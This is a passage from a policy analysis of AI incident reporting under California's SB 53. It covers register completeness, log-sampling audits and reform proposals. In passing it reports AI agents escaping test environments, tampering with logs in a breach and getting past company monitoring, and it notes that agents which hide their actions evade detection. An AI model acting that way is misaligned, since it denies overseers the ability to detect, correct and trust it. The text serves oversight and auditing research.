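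Developers did not have a strong habit of reporting incidents before SB 53 took effect. Rishi Bommasani, who works on a Stanford project that tracks AI companies' transparency, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group had studied regularly produced incident reports. The law may have changed that, but legislators may have trouble finding out because the reports they receive can omit passages that a company considers trade secrets.

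### Which older patterns have appeared

The table sets out what is known about each duty. A dash means that reporting has not begun or that no count is public.

| Duty | Entries | Expected number | Where entries or details are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies list their AI uses | 3,611 (2025) | Unknown | Exclusions, agencies that filed nothing in early years, blank risk details |
| New York employers post bias audits | 18 among 391 employers (2023) | Unknown, because employers decide whether they are covered | Scope, and some employers withholding audits |
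| British departments publish algorithm records | 33 (January 2025) | Unknown | Probably filing |
| Companies register high-risk AI in the EU | – | – | Rules start in December 2027 |
| Carmakers report driver-assistance crashes | 392 (to May 2022) | Unknown | Crashes the company never hears about |
| OpenAI assigns risk tiers to new models | 0 published (to September 2026) | 12, on the Midas Project's reading | Filing, or a dispute about what was promised |
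| Developers report critical safety incidents in California | – | Unknown | Narrow definition, and incidents nobody notices |

The scope gap is the best-documented of the older patterns. Employers in New York can avoid being covered by the law by describing their hiring process differently, and the Hugging Face breach fell outside California's definition. Rule changes have already made trends hard to interpret in both the federal inventory and the crash reports. Tesla looks worse in its share of the crash reports partly because it knows about more of its cars' crashes.

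Deliberate concealment is harder to assess. Cruise left out a crucial fact, and auditors describe clients who withheld bias audits, but these cases don't establish how common concealment is. There is also too little evidence to tell whether fines make AI reports more complete. Cruise is only one company, it lost its permits as well as paying fines, and it soon stopped running robotaxis, so its later reports aren't a useful comparison.

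Researchers could already measure how complete the crash reports are, because police and insurers record many of the same crashes. They would first have to establish whether the automated system was on, which a police report may not mention. For critical safety incidents, researchers have no initial list to compare with other records. California's first summary, due from January 2027, may provide a count, but a count of zero could mean either that no reportable incidents occurred or that nobody reported them.

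## Designing AI incident reporting so that gaps can be found

Like a chemical release or a workplace injury, an AI incident can go unreported because of a failure at any of four steps (coverage, noticing, recognition and filing). Some of these gaps are easier to find for AI than in the older settings, and others are harder.

### What carries over from the older inventories

The early toxics inventory had more than 10,000 nonreporters, and the EPA had no list of them. By contrast, so few companies train AI models above the threshold in the state laws that an official could phone all of them in a day. Regulators should therefore have little trouble identifying which companies must report, and the main difficulty is finding the incidents those companies leave out.

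Serious incidents are also rare, which makes capture-recapture almost useless. Suppose developers report three incidents in a year and members of the public report two. If one incident is on both lists, the formula gives a total of six. If two are on both lists, it gives three, and if none are, it gives no answer because it would require dividing by zero. Comparing the lists is still worthwhile, since the state can ask a developer about any incident that only the public reported.

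AI developers' logs give an auditor better raw material than most employers' records do. But the developer holds the logs, and the model may be able to tamper with them. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents did so in the Hugging Face breach. An auditor therefore needs logs from a system the model cannot alter.

Publishing details is also riskier for AI incidents than for chemical releases. An account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the attack, whereas nobody can misuse the fact that a factory released 2,000 pounds of solvent. People with confidential access will therefore have to do much of the checking that journalists and university researchers did for the older inventories.

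### How to read an empty register

If every event has the same chance of being reported, and one report doesn't make another more likely, then

chance of no reports = (1 − completeness)^events

At 30% completeness, ten events produce no report about 3% of the time, and two events produce none about half the time. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of events that would leave the register empty less than 5% of the time.

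| Completeness | No reports from 2 events | No reports from 5 events | No reports from 10 events | Events that an empty register makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 29 or more |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 9 or more |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 or more |
| 70% | 9% | 0.2% | Almost 0% | 3 or more |

An empty register is therefore decent evidence against a large number of incidents, provided completeness is not very low. But it could easily have missed one or two, which matters a great deal when a single incident could kill dozens of people.

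The calculation is too optimistic if each developer makes one decision for all its incidents. Suppose 30% of developers report everything and the rest report nothing. Completeness is still 30% on average, but if all ten events happened at one developer, the chance of an empty register is 70% instead of 3%. If five developers had two events each, the chance is 17%. With so few developers, one legal department's interpretation of the law could determine what the whole register contains.

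### California's first summary

The emergency office's first yearly summary is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It might be late. A California Legislature analysis of another bill found that the same office had 23 unfinished reports on its responses to past disasters, some dating back to 2017. If no summary appears in January, readers could not conclude anything from that about the number of incidents.

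A summary with a count of zero would be hard to interpret too. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, limits the summary to incidents that the office has reviewed. The office has to review developers' reports, but it doesn't have to review those from the public, and it might not yet have reviewed a report that arrived in December. The statute also lets the office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. If it does, a developer could report an incident to the federal government without reporting it to California.

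The narrow definition of a reportable incident probably matters more than any of this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold. If none of these incidents met it either, the register could be empty for the year and still include everything that had to be reported.

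The office could make its summary much more informative without naming anyone. It could state how many reports it received and how many it reviewed, which legal category each incident fell into, whether the developer or an outsider discovered it, and how long discovery took. It could also state how many developers the law covers and how many of them filed nothing. The statute requires only "anonymized and aggregated information", which permits all of this, although if there were only one or two incidents, even the category might reveal the company.

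Developers with no reportable incidents could also be required to say so in a yearly statement, just as US agencies that don't use AI must already report that they don't. Signing a false statement would make it harder for a company to claim later that it never considered the question. SB 53 already bans some false or misleading statements, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments exempted those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption would protect a company that had looked for incidents and missed one, and perhaps also a company that had barely looked, so the statement should describe what the company searched.

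The office can also compare incident reports with large developers' summaries of their internal risk assessments, which normally arrive every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If a summary describes an agent that got past the company's monitoring but no incident report covers it, the office can ask why. This check takes almost no resources, but it can't uncover an incident that the company left out of both.

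### How many logs an auditor has to read

To learn how complete the register is, an auditor can draw logs at random and look for incidents that nobody reported. The number needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

logs needed = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − share of logs with an unreported incident)

When incidents are rare, the number of logs the auditor needs is very close to 3 divided by the share of logs that hold an unreported incident. If that share is one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 logs. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one person 15 years.

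Screening the logs first can greatly reduce the work. For example, a program could flag logs in which a model contacted a computer outside the test. Suppose a million logs contain 100 incidents, and the program flags 2% of the logs and catches 80% of the incidents. The 20,000 flagged logs then contain 80 incidents, or one in every 250 logs.

| Logs the auditor draws from | Share with an unreported incident | Logs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
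|---|---|---|
| All logs | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| The 2% that the screen flags | 1 in 250 | About 750 |
| The other 98% | 1 in 49,000 | About 147,000 |

The auditor can read 750 logs in about 19 weeks. If this sample contains three unreported incidents, the flagged group probably contains about 80 unreported incidents, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 233. If the developer had reported 20 other incidents from the same group, its reporting for that group was about 20% complete, with a plausible range of 8% to 54%. This estimate is very imprecise, but it would be the first measurement of completeness for any AI incident register.

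All this assumes that reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they miss half, they need to read twice as many logs to find the same number, and their estimate of the total will be half the true number. Two reviewers could read the same logs separately to see how often one catches what the other missed. This wouldn't reveal incidents that look innocent to both, such as a real break-in that reads like a successful exercise.

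The auditor also has to sample some logs that the screen did not flag, because the 80% figure is a guess until someone checks it. In practice, this check can only detect a screen that is failing badly. If 750 unflagged logs contain no incidents, the other 980,000 could still contain up to about 3,900. A sample of 10,000 with no incidents lowers that limit to about 290, still more than the 80 in the flagged group. But without any such sample, a developer that knows what the screen flags could pass every audit while its models misbehave in other ways.

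Incidents may be much rarer than one log in 10,000. If each of the three incidents in Anthropic's first search took up a single transcript, a person would have to read about 89,000 of the 141,000 transcripts, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The later search flagged 1.9% of its transcripts, close to the 2% in the example, but that still left 9.2 million, far too many for people to find four incidents by random reading. Random samples are good for measuring common misbehaviour and checking automated reviewers, but poor for finding a single disaster. Similarly, extra random inspections in India caught more violations but no more of the extreme polluters.

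Incidents that involve many agents are easier to find by random sampling. If 700 agents join an attack and each leaves one log in a pool of a million, checking about 4,300 random logs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 700.

These numbers mean little if logs are missing, as they were in Anthropic's first search. An auditor could compare the logs with a second source, such as records of computing time, and ask about any period when the machines were busy but no logs exist.

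### Which step each proposal would repair

Most reform proposals begin with the rule's scope, where legislators left some gaps deliberately. The Assembly's analysis shows that they amended SB 53 so that some categories of incident count only if harm results. In September 2026, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that developers had recently disclosed.

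Arnold and Llerena propose broader triggers that would cover unexpected events and security failures. They also want the laws to focus more on models that the public cannot use, because developers tend to run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. They would let an agency revise the list of reportable events as it learns which ones are informative, and stop requiring reports on events that everyone understands. This is sensible, but every revision would break the trend in the counts, as OSHA's new definitions did in 2002. The agency could mostly avoid this problem by counting incidents under both the old and the new rules for a year.

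They also point out that a reporting rule can make companies notice less. If a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for that assessment, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. A wider definition therefore needs to come with a minimum standard for assessment.

Other proposals would bring in more people who might notice an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identify seven choices that a designer has to make:

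- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's name
- what the recipient does with a report

Wei and Heim favour separate channels for the different groups that might know about an incident. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation workers. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the agency's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

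This success may not carry over to AI, because a collision at an airport has many potential witnesses and some AI incidents have none outside the developer. Suppose a developer reports 30% of its incidents, and three other groups each have an independent 10% chance of reporting any given one. Together, the four would report 49% of incidents. But if the incidents never leave the developer's own computers, the other groups cannot report them, and the total stays at 30%. More reporting channels would help most with incidents that harm users and outside companies.

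Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. They support compulsion with evidence from hospitals. New York's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. This 63-to-1 ratio exaggerates the effect of compulsion if the two systems covered different events, and the voluntary one was meant for deaths and severe harm. Still, the different definitions would have to explain a very large gap for compulsion to seem unimportant.

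Dixon and Frase also want automatic data collection, like flight recorders on aircraft, and a shared classification for incidents. Automatic recording could capture evidence that a company would otherwise never collect. A shared classification would help staff recognise what to report and help officials tell when several reports describe the same incident. Officials would need this help because many incidents are reported more than once. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, or about five per incident.

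Someone has to check whether companies file the reports they owe. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Arnold and Llerena propose giving agencies the power to investigate, since officials often learn which details they need only after an incident. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, officials would have wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to investigate the causes of major incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for crashes.

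Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, want governments to verify what companies claim about risk, sort incident information by importance and obtain enough detail about serious cases. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53. California already trusts developers to write their own safety frameworks and file their own reports, but it has barely begun to verify what they say.

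| Proposal | Step it would mainly repair | What could still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena: broader triggers, investigative powers | Coverage, and details after filing | Incidents that nobody at the company notices |
| Wei and Heim: separate channels for different reporters | Noticing, and filing by people other than the developer | Incidents that only the developer can see |
| Dixon and Frase: compulsory, voluntary and public reports, automatic recording | Noticing, recognition and filing | Incidents in logs that nobody reads |
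| Singer and colleagues: verification and sorting of reports | Filing, and use of the reports | Incidents outside the legal definition |

California may soon adopt parts of several of these. The recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 would expand incident reporting and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September are much narrower, and neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. One creates voluntary, state-approved verifiers, and the other creates a register of AI auditors that starts in 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New California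 laws usually take effect the following January, so without a special two-thirds vote, a law passed in 2027 would come too late to change what developers report that year.

The executive order had raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside the companies for periodic audits. Of these ideas, it is the best suited to finding unreported incidents, because a verifier on site could select logs at random, provided the company cannot choose the logs or dismiss the verifier.

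A larger fine would also make companies more likely to file. The Assembly's amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In the earlier example, a company that would lose $5 million from disclosure is better off reporting only if its chance of being found out is above 83%. With the original $10 million fine, that threshold would have been 33%.

### Learning from reports and counting them

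One objection to all this checking is that an incomplete register can still be useful. If its purpose is to help engineers learn from failures, a few detailed reports may be more useful than a perfect count. A national database of voluntary patient safety reports works this way. According to Dixon and Frase, its managers admit that nobody can use it to calculate how often safety events happen.

This is right when the same kind of failure keeps happening. At 30% completeness, a failure that occurs 20 times in a year has a 99.9% chance of producing at least one report, and engineers can then start fixing it. A single report can also start a search elsewhere, as OpenAI's disclosure did at Anthropic. Nobody needed to know how many other breaches had gone unreported to begin that search.

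The argument fails for rare events. A failure that occurs once has only a 30% chance of appearing in the same register, and a new and dangerous kind of behaviour may well occur only once before it causes damage. The argument also fails when the missing incidents differ from the reported ones. An agent that hides what it did is harder to notice than a clumsy one, so engineers who study only reported incidents may learn mostly how to stop clumsy agents.

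An incomplete register also can't reliably show whether a fix worked. In 2001, New York introduced hospital protocols to prevent operations on the wrong patient or body part. Dixon and Frase credit them with helping to reduce reported cases from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large between two years would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. A small drop in reporting could also have produced the decline. The protocols may well have worked, but these counts are too small and too dependent on hospitals' honesty to prove it.

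Wei and Heim found few systems that try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. People tell a regulator less if it can fine them for what they say. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems. For AI, that could mean a compulsory register of serious incidents, which auditors check for completeness, and a protected channel for near misses, which nobody treats as a count of how many occur. California has not separated learning from accountability, since incident reports can reach the attorney general, who enforces the law.

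Protecting reporters is harder in AI than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. AI has only a few large developers, so a description of an incident may identify the company even after an official has removed its name. The protected channel would therefore need a legal promise not to use the reports for punishment, in addition to anonymity.

### Cost, trade secrets and security

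Companies object that wider reporting takes up staff time, possibly during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would let developers report less urgent events periodically. They would also let a developer send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the incident. They argue that most of the burden is in producing the information, so once it exists, the state should share it with everyone who can use it.

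Random checks of logs would cost more, but not necessarily much. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, reading 750 flagged logs for an hour each would cost $150,000. Reading 147,000 unflagged ones would cost over $29 million, so it makes sense to check a smaller sample and state what that sample can't rule out. The state also needs staff to read the reports it receives. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California policy report, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get.

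Trade secrets are a fair concern, since a full incident report might describe how a company trains or tests its models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers send safety-critical information to government and other developers, and key parts of it to independent experts. Sharing with other developers is the most awkward part because they are competitors, but they could learn that a certain kind of test environment is leaky without learning what the company was testing in it.

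The security objection is stronger. A report on how an agent got past a company's monitoring may describe a weakness that still exists, and a state office that collects many such reports becomes a target for spies. SB 53 already limits access to developers' internal risk summaries to staff who need them. But secrecy has drawbacks too. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of these assessments, since the federal government is better placed to handle national security threats. They also note that outside experts asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach, which they could do only because the companies had published an account of it.

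Checking a register for gaps requires information that is much less sensitive than learning from the incidents does. To match two lists of incidents, a researcher needs each incident's date, the developer, the kind of system affected and perhaps the victim, but not the method of attack. California's law does not name independent researchers as recipients of incident reports. A legislature could add a small vetted team that sees the full reports, compares them with logs and outside records, and publishes only its estimate of how many incidents are missing.
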